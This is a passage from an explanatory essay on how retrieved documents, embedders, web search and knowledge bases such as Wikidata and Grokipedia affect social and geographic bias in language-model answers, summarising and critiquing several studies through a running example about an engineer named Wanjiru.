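The documents had much less effect on disambiguated questions. With stereotyped documents, Qwen-72B-Instruct's score went from 1.19 to −0.50 and o4-mini's from −4.56 to −3.77. If the question states who took the notes, the model can read the answer there, and a sentence about women in general adds nothing. The retrieved sentences matter more when the question leaves this open, because they are then the only text that seems to bear on it. A question about Wanjiru is more like an ambiguous question if the search has found nothing about her in particular.

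Zhang and colleagues also tried several remedies. Having GPT-3.5 write a neutral summary of the documents before the model read them lowered GPT-3.5's own score from 14.53 to 6.38 and Qwen-7B-Instruct's from 24.01 to 18.30. They call further training on pairs of better and worse answers a robust solution, but it lowered Qwen-7B-Instruct's score less, to 21.68, which is more than twice the model's original score without retrieval.

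These collections were deliberately extreme. Even the mixed one consisted entirely of sentences from bias datasets, unlike any working encyclopedia or company archive. The experiment shows that stereotypes in documents can pass into answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary text.

### Ordinary and carefully cleaned documents

Retrieving ordinary text can reduce measured bias. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five passages of about 250 words each, from either Wikipedia or C4, a filtered collection of web pages. On a combined set of three bias tests, the overall score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4. Scores fell for nine of ten types of bias, including gender (2.11 to 1.66 with both collections), and rose for socioeconomic status.

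Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied outside text counteracts predictions based on stereotypes. Alternatively, long passages that are barely relevant to the question may make the model less sure of any word, stereotyped or not. The two collections had almost the same effect despite differing greatly in quality, which would fit either explanation.

The improvement disappeared when the model reasoned step by step before answering. With retrieval and reasoning together, the overall score was 3.41 for Wikipedia and 3.53 for C4, compared with 2.77 for reasoning alone. Many current models reason before they answer, so this may be the more relevant result. But it comes from single runs of a small model released in 2024, and today's reasoning models have had far more training to reason.

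Even carefully chosen documents can make a model's answers less fair. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) turned BBQ questions into documents. The fair documents were disambiguated questions with their correct answers, and the unfair ones were ambiguous questions with biased answers. They used similar collections for two other tasks, including predicting students' reading scores. A collection with 20% unfair documents was enough to produce biased answers. A collection with no unfair documents still made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini less fair in most categories of bias, and did so consistently for gender, age and socioeconomic status.

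Without documents, the models often answered "I do not know", but with documents they chose a definite answer more often, and some of those answers followed stereotypes. This is perhaps because every fair BBQ document described a situation with a clear answer. A model that has just read several such cases may treat the next one as clear too. The same effect could explain why o4-mini's score rose slightly even with anti-stereotyped documents.

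Something similar could happen to Wanjiru. A model without documents might answer "I don't know" when asked who designed a little-known footbridge in Nyeri. If a search returns articles about other footbridges and the men who designed them, the model could be more likely to give a name, even though every article is accurate and free of stereotypes.

Hu and colleagues also found that using only fair documents about one characteristic may not keep a model's answers about it fair. In one test, the documents about race were all fair but those about another characteristic were not. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the unfair documents concerned nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. GPT-4o-mini showed some of the same effect, but from different categories, so it would be hard to predict which documents will make answers less fair. As in Zhang and colleagues' study,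 summarising the documents first helped more than the other techniques they tried.

The reading-score results are harder to interpret because one of the fairness measures, statistical parity, counts any difference between girls' and boys' predicted scores as unfair, even when it reflects a real difference in their scores.

### Can the search itself be biased?

Many questions have more than one right answer, and the search influences which one the model gives. For *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) wrote questions to which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as one asking for a famous athlete who has broken several records. Simone Biles and many men would all be correct answers, so any bias is in which one the model selects.

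They measured the bias of every part of the system on the same scale:

b = (number about women − number about men) / total

The total is the number of answers for the model and the number of top-ranked documents for the embedder. Scores range from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women). Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored −0.57 without retrieval, which is about 78 men for every 22 women if each answer names either a man or a woman. The embedder scored −0.25 on passages from Wikipedia. With retrieval, the model scored −0.64, so its answers skewed slightly further toward men. Across the six models tested, adding retrieval changed the score by at most 0.10 in either direction.

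The researchers then trained embedders with many different degrees of bias and connected them to each model. The results followed a straight line:

R = sE + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E is the embedder's bias, and L is the model's bias without documents. The sensitivity s is how much the system's bias changes when the embedder's bias changes, and ε covers other influences, such as the relevance of the documents.

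According to this formula, a neutral embedder leaves the model's own bias in the answers, and only an embedder biased the other way can cancel it. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, R reached zero only when the embedder had a bias of 0.32 towards women. A line through that point and the original one (E = −0.25, R = −0.64) puts R at about −0.36 for a neutral embedder. The embedders that produced balanced answers found relevant documents almost as well as the original one.

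Retraining the embedder is an attractive remedy because an embedder with 109 million parameters takes much less compute to retrain than a model thousands of times as large. But the right tilt depends on the model and the topic. On political questions, the same Llama model needed a tilt of only 0.04 to balance liberal and conservative answers, while Mistral needed 0.53. Someone also has to choose equal numbers of men and women as the goal. That may be reasonable for famous athletes, but it would misrepresent a profession if readers took the answers as a sample of its members.

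The share of stereotyped documents that a search returns doesn't reliably predict how biased the answers are, either. Zhang and colleagues compared three search methods on their mixed collection. The method that matched words directly returned the lowest share of stereotyped documents (46%), but GPT-3.5 had its highest bias score when using it (17.41). With the method that returned the highest share (59%), GPT-3.5 scored 9.77.

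### Does retrieval fill coverage gaps?

Retrieval should help more with missing facts than with stereotypes, and models still lack many facts. When models had to answer from their weights in Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's tests, those of every family and size did worst on lists about Africa and Asia.

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, by Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, compares regions most directly. They collected 600 news claims, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. Three models labelled each claim "true", "false" or "unclear", first given the claim alone, then with tools for looking up Wikipedia pages, and then with the article the claim came from, which for false claims was the official fact check. The researchers grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the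 South.

| Model | Claim alone: North / South | With Wikipedia: North / South | With the right article: North / South |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

When given the right article, the models were 97% to 100% accurate in every region, so they could read about Africa as well as they could read about North America. This was a fairly easy reading test because the claim was often the article's headline or one of its first sentences.

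Access to Wikipedia made all three models less accurate. Claude's accuracy gap between North and South grew from 14 points to 29, LLaMA's grew from 14 to 16, and GPT-4o's stayed at 19. Results were worst for Africa, where Claude's accuracy fell from 66% to 24%.

Most of the accuracy the models lost with Wikipedia came from "unclear" verdicts, which counted as wrong. GPT-4o gave 184 of these with the claim alone and 396 with Wikipedia. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right 94% of the time without Wikipedia and 97% with it. Claude was right 92% of the time in both cases. The models had mostly become more cautious after searching Wikipedia for news that it often didn't contain. The paper doesn't break down the "unclear" verdicts by region, so they may not account for all of the wider gap.

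Some of the failures came from the search tools, which could fetch a Wikipedia page only by its name and a section only by its exact heading. In the paper's example, GPT-4o tried two headings that didn't exist before it found one that did. Other failures came from Wikipedia itself, because many local news stories never appear there. The study doesn't count these two kinds of failure separately. The models it tested were from 2024, and current ones are much better at using search tools.

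A model searching the web may not find the right page, even when it exists. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 American claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. Built-in web search helped only moderately, though PolitiFact's ratings were freely available online. Giving the models summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles more than tripled their scores on average. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mainly had to find the right summary and copy the rating, which a good web search would also have let them do. The weak point was therefore the search rather than the source or the models' ability to use it, even though the web covers the United States unusually well.

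Supplying the facts isn't always enough to close a gap between regions. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on questions such as the distance between two towns, using places in 201 countries and territories. When answering from their weights, most models did worse on low-income countries than on richer ones. When the researchers put the correct facts in the prompt, all nine did, and the gap grew.

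The tasks are very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the near-perfect results with the right article. A model checking a claim can find the answer in the text, whereas a model given the coordinates of two towns still has to calculate. Even with correct facts and a tool for running code, the best model answered only 65% of the questions correctly. Missing knowledge may have hidden part of the gap, because a model that lacks the facts fails for rich and poor countries alike. It is less clear why models calculate less accurately for poorer countries. One possible reason is that the researchers couldn't generate every type of question for every group of countries, so some groups may have had harder questions.

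### What a live web search returns

Most people who use retrieval do so through a chatbot that searches the web, where nobody has chosen the documents. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared Google, Bing and Yahoo with four AI systems (GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok). They wrote queries about 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries and varied the query's language and the user's apparent location. All the events took place after the models' training data ended, so the models needed to search.

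For people searching from their own country in their own language, only 41.3% of the news that the search engines returned was local. The AI systems' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, and they generally drew on a narrower range of sources. The researchers counted sources and didn't check whether the answers were right. A foreign news agency may report an election well, but it is much less likely to report who designed a footbridge, and the only article that names Wanjiru is probably on a local news site.

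*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines returned fewer sources than traditional ones but tended to favour less popular sites, so a preference for famous websites doesn't seem to fully explain which sources they choose. Of the sites they cited, 37% didn't appear in the traditional results. They also favoured pages with a clear structure and easily readable text, which could help a small newspaper with a well-made website and hurt one that posts scanned pages.

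Web search can also introduce a political slant. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sites their models cited when checking claims leaned strongly liberal, based on the politics of the Twitter users who had shared links to them. This measures a site's audience rather than its accuracy, so an answer that relied on such sites could be entirely correct and slanted only in which true facts it included.

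The language of a retrieved document can also make it harder for a model to use. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered questions from recent news in five languages, and accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower when the documents were not translated into English. Arabic was the only African language among the five, and the loss could well be larger for an article in Kikuyu.

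They also cite a study that measured both coverage and stereotypes. Connecting Gemini to Google search made it slightly more accurate on questions about different cultures, but also more likely to choose stereotyped answers on questions that test for them. Similarly, a search might supply Wanjiru's name and gender but make the model more confident in writing "he" for a colleague of hers whom no website mentions.

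## Is the knowledge base itself less biased, and who decides what it says?

The knowledge base Wikidata has many of the same gaps as the web, although it should be more reliable than a web search because people can check each fact before a model reads it. It has far more entries for men than for women, and far more for Germans than for Vietnamese people. Its main advantage is that anyone can count these gaps and fill them, though we know very little about how much filling them changes a model's answers.

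*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) reviews 18 papers on social bias in knowledge bases and traces where that bias enters. Volunteers write many of the facts and bring their own interests to the work. Designers decide which relations and categories exist. Programs extract other facts from text and make more mistakes about some groups than others. The triple (Mill Road footbridge, designed by, Wanjiru) could go missing at any of these points.

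### Who writes the entries?

Wikidata's volunteers mostly work on subjects that interest them. Some also run bots, programs that can add thousands of statements at once. *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production* (Ma and Zhang, 2023) compares the results for Germany and Vietnam, which have populations of similar size. The figures are averages per person, except in the first row.

| | German citizens | Vietnamese citizens |
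|---|---|---|
| People with an entry | 290,750 | 4,744 |
| Statements | 20.9 | 13.0 |
| Languages in which the name appears | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| Links to Wikipedia and its sister sites | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Edits by people | 37.6 | 28.3 |
| Edits by bots | 36.3 | 16.0 |

Wikidata has 61 German entries for every Vietnamese one. It takes much of its content from Wikipedia, but the German Wikipedia had only about 2.2 times as many articles as the Vietnamese, so this can't fully explain the gap. The number of Wikidata editors probably matters more. 3,419 had declared that they were proficient in German and 90 in Vietnamese, although most editors don't declare their languages.

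Bots account for about two thirds of the difference in edits per entry. They often import existing datasets, so a country whose libraries and archives have put their catalogues online probably gets many more entries. Kenyan engineers might be well covered if their professional body published a register and someone wrote a bot to import it.

The Vietnamese entries have slightly more links to Wikipedia, perhaps because a Vietnamese person has to be better known to get an entry at all. If so, the averages understate the gap, because they leave out people without entries.

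### Which people have an entry?

Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, audited the entries of 6.5 million people as they stood on 6 August 2026. Editors don't fill in every property for everyone, so each figure in the last column describes only the people whose entries include that property.

| Property | People who have it | What the entries show |
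|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80.3% | 28.7% women |
| Citizenship | 38.3% | About 53% of statements name a country in Western Europe or North America, which have 14% of the world's population |
| Birthplace | 36.1% | 2.5% rural, compared with 27.4% worldwide |
| Ethnic group | 1.2% | African American 22.4%, Han Chinese 18.2%, Ashkenazi Jewish 14.1%, Euro-American 12.8% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.2% | 75.5% not heterosexual |

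Women made up 14.8% of the computer scientists and 81.4% of the nurses. Only 5.1% of all the people had a name entered in Swahili, compared with 68.2% in German.

The last two rows of the table seem to reflect reporting bias. In the surveys Kronk used for comparison, about 12% of people were not heterosexual, so editors evidently record sexual orientation mainly when they think it is worth mentioning. The same habit would explain why African American is the most common ethnic group. A program that estimated missing values from the recorded ones would get the proportions badly wrong, even if every statement in Wikidata were true.

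The figure for rural birthplaces is much less certain than it looks. It leaves out 508,270 people whose birthplace Kronk couldn't classify, often because the place's entry had no coordinates. Small villages are the most likely to lack them. If all of those birthplaces were rural, the share would be 23.6%, close to the world figure. The citizenship figures also need some care, because the paper puts the overrepresentation of Western Europe and North America at 5.5 times, but dividing 53% by 14% gives about 3.8.

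### What should the numbers be compared with?

Kronk compares gender coverage with a benchmark of 50%, which shows how far Wikidata is from covering men and women equally, but not how much of the difference its editors caused. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves et al., 2025), a review of 45 papers, separates gaps that arise within Wikidata from gaps that it inherits from its sources or from the world. In its example of the first kind, non-Western artists have about a quarter as many statements as Western ones, which their number and importance don't justify. For the second kind, it gives the example that some countries have elected few women to the European Parliament, which no edit to Wikidata can change.

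Suppose Wikidata has entries for 100 Kenyan engineers and 8 of them are women. Compared with Kenya's population, about 42 women are missing. If 12% of Kenya's engineers are women, only 4 are missing compared with the profession. If 8% of the engineers named in Kenyan newspapers are women, Wikidata matches its sources, though the newspapers may have overlooked women like Wanjiru. Only this last comparison helps much in judging what Wikidata's editors did with the material they had.

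Ripoll and colleagues also warn against judging an entry's completeness by comparing it with well-known entries, because those may have gaps too. Edit counts are no more reliable, since an entry that nobody edits may be finished or neglected.

Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter's earlier study, *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (2021), shows how much the method matters. They compared people of all eras with today's population, a limitation they acknowledge. They put Africa's share of citizenships at 0.00%, probably because they counted only the 50 most common countries and none of those was African. They also write that Wikidata underrepresents every race except white people, but in their table Black people make up 18.6% of those with a stated ethnic group and 14.8% of the world, and Asian people are overrepresented too. Selective recording of ethnicity could easily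 produce these high shares. It may also distort their result for engineers, 70.7% of whom were white.

It is possible to allow for the overall shortage of women when judging a single occupation. Das, Guda and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity matters*, use the score

θ = Mₒ/M − Fₒ/F

Mₒ and Fₒ are the numbers of men and women with the occupation, and M and F are the total numbers of men and women in the data. If 50 of 1,000 men and 5 of 250 women are engineers, θ is 50/1,000 − 5/250 = 0.03, so the occupation leans male even after adjusting for the data having four times as many men. The results differed between the 13 countries and regions studied. "Activist", for example, leaned female in the Middle Eastern data and was neutral in the Western data, so a single global figure can hide regional differences.

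Kraft and Usbeck argue that accuracy isn't enough. A knowledge base that lists only men as presidents of the United States is correct, but a program that predicts new facts from it may infer that women can't hold the office. They would prefer data that describe the world as it should be. That is hard to accept for a fact store, because an entry listing a woman as president would be false. The harm comes from using the entries to guess about other people, so it makes more sense to restrict those guesses than to change the entries.

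### What can an entry record?

A schema sets out which relations and categories a knowledge base allows. Kraft and Usbeck point out that its designers face choices such as how many people someone can be married to and whether to class a person as a terrorist or a protester. If a schema had a relation for a bridge's architect but none for its engineer, even an editor who had the planning documents couldn't record Wanjiru's work accurately.

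Wikidata has no single formal schema, and volunteers have built its structure piece by piece. Ripoll and colleagues found templates for Swedish footballers and Chilean women footballers, but for no other footballers. A template reminds editors which facts to enter, so players from countries without one may end up with less complete entries, even if nobody intended it.

### Which facts reach the model?

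Developers usually load only part of a knowledge base into a model's store. For *Facts as Experts*, Verga and colleagues kept only triples whose subject and object appeared together at least ten times on Wikipedia pages, which left 1.54 million. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wikidata had about 1.15 billion statements at the end of 2020. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because many Wikidata statements give a date or catalogue number instead of linking two entities.

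If a volunteer entered Wanjiru as the designer of the footbridge, this filter would discard the triple. The filter brings back the need for repetition in text, which the store was meant to avoid. The threshold was chosen for one experiment, and a developer could set it to zero, but someone has to decide what to leave out whenever a store has limited room.

LMLM and Co-LMLM have no such threshold. Instead, a language model marks which parts of a text count as facts, and it may miss more facts about some people than about others. Kraft and Usbeck describe several older extraction programs with this fault. One made more errors in recognising women's names than men's, and a range of others did worse on average with non-white names. Another identified marriages more reliably for men, although its data contained more married women. Current models are far better at this task, but Feldman and colleagues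 checked their annotators on only 25 articles, which is too few to show whether the annotators miss facts about women or Kenyans more often than facts about other people.

### Can people fill the gaps?

Anyone can list the Kenyan engineers in Wikidata, see who is missing and add them with a source. The site records each change.

Several campaigns recruit volunteers for this work, including Women in Red, AfroCROWD and Art+Feminism. Kronk recommends them and writes that they can measurably reduce gaps, but the audit covers a single day, so it couldn't detect a change.

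Older figures suggest a modest improvement. Kraft and Usbeck cite a 2022 study in which women were 20% of the people in Wikidata and about 10% of people had no stated gender, so women were about 22% of those with a stated gender, compared with Kronk's 28.7%. But the share with no stated gender had doubled by 2026, and women's share of everyone rose only from 20% to 23%. Neither measure separates the effects of campaigns, bots and the growing number of women in public life.

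Filling gaps in bulk can also introduce errors. Shaik and colleagues took a catalogue of 112 Black scientists and used a program to match them to Wikidata, so that a bot could add the missing people and facts. The program matched 93.75% of the people correctly but only 59% of their occupations. Unless someone checked the list by hand first, the bot would give some scientists the wrong profession. The paper describes the data as ready to insert but reports no change to Wikidata.

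The more important test would be to repair a fact store and then see whether a language model's answers about the affected people improve. No one seems to have published such a test. Two partial substitutes suggest different answers.

Some simpler models turn a knowledge base into vectors and use them to predict missing facts. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which researchers added real women to a sample of Wikidata until the five most common occupations had equal numbers of men and women. The retrained models predicted more women than before, but women's share of the predictions fell further below their share of the data. Another group added invented women to male-dominated occupations, and the bias changed inconsistently across occupations. A fact store mostly looks up existing facts rather than predicting new ones, so these results apply mainly to people who still have no entry.

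In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits that a group of animal welfare advocates made to 115 Wikipedia pages. Training a model on that material lowered its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 32% on other writing about animal welfare. Training on unrelated text had no such effect. This shows that a few volunteers can influence how a model handles a subject. The same method would work equally well for a campaign with worse sources. Lower perplexity doesn't mean that the model's answers are more accurate, however, and one of the three researchers belongs to the group that made the edits.

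### What if people disagree about a fact?

A knowledge base has to handle disputed facts somehow. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which crowd workers had to state whether Catalonia is part of Spain, and their answers differed widely. The researcher who ran it suggested asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds, so that others could trace where an answer came from.

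Wikidata doesn't force its editors to agree on one answer. As *Machine Knowledge* (2020) explains, it treats every statement as a claim, and rival claims can stand side by side. Each can have references, and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated, which *DaMuEL* (2023) describes as showing how much confidence the statement deserves. The entry for the Mill Road footbridge could therefore contain two claims:

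- designed by the director, with the newspaper article as its reference, deprecated
- designed by Wanjiru, with the planning documents as its reference, preferred

Keeping the wrong claim is useful because the next person who reads the newspaper article can see that editors have already considered and rejected it.

Editors still have to decide which sources to trust. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) found that Wikidata editors mainly disputed policies and working practices, but also disagreed about what kinds of source could support a fact. If editors accepted newspapers but not scanned council documents, the two ranks would be reversed. That rule would look neutral but do the most harm to people the press ignores.

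A model may never receive any of this information. The triples in Facts as Experts have no field for a reference or a rank. If both claims passed the filter, the model would have two designers for the footbridge and no indication that editors had rejected one.

### What changes when one company controls the store?

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, and presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. AI systems retrieve its articles in much the same way as they retrieve triples from a fact store. By March 2026 they had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times and Wikipedia roughly 25 million times.

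Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,000 articles in the first days after its launch. More than half stated that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Of all Grokipedia articles, 5.5% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it. Because Wikipedia's blacklist is not a neutral standard for judging a rival, they also used reliability scores that combine several outside ratings. Sources in the upper range of that scale made up 21.3% of Grokipedia's citations and 27.4% of Wikipedia's.

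Grokipedia's articles also give readers fewer references to check than Wikipedia's. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects and counted 21 references per thousand words in Grokipedia and 35 in Wikipedia. In the pairs that differed most in content, Grokipedia's sources leaned further to the right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion.

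Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked at the wording itself. A program estimated, for each sentence, how likely it was that the author supported conservatives and how likely that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two. The researchers then compared the biographies of 1,022 politicians with a standard score of their voting records in Congress, where negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by

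shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates the differences between politicians and doesn't favour a party. The slope supports the first conclusion. But the constant of 0.067 means that a politician exactly in the middle also moves right, as does everyone with a score above about −0.3, so the exaggeration is uneven. The program also can't distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions at length.

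Researchers found no sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money. But there were just 27 such candidates, so the researchers could rule out only a fairly large effect.

Wikipedia has a slant too. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral on average, although Grok's ratings of the two differed only slightly. Claude rated a quarter of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral, so the percentages depend heavily on the judge. The ranking is more reliable, but the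 judges could share a bias.

Since stereotyped documents can make a model's answers more stereotyped, a slant in Wikipedia or Grokipedia could spread to chatbots that retrieve their articles. Readers can do more about a slant in Wikipedia, because its edits and arguments are public and anyone can join in. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes for Grok to approve. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 Grokipedia pages and found no decision on any suggestion after late April. Before then, Grok had accepted about three quarters of factual corrections, often within minutes. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The public feed of edits had disappeared, and the log listed some corrections as rejected even though the articles contained them.

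If Grokipedia credited the footbridge to the director, Wanjiru could have submitted the planning documents in May and would still have been waiting in August. On Wikidata she could change the entry herself. Another editor might change it back, but both edits would stay in the public history, and she could ask that editor why.
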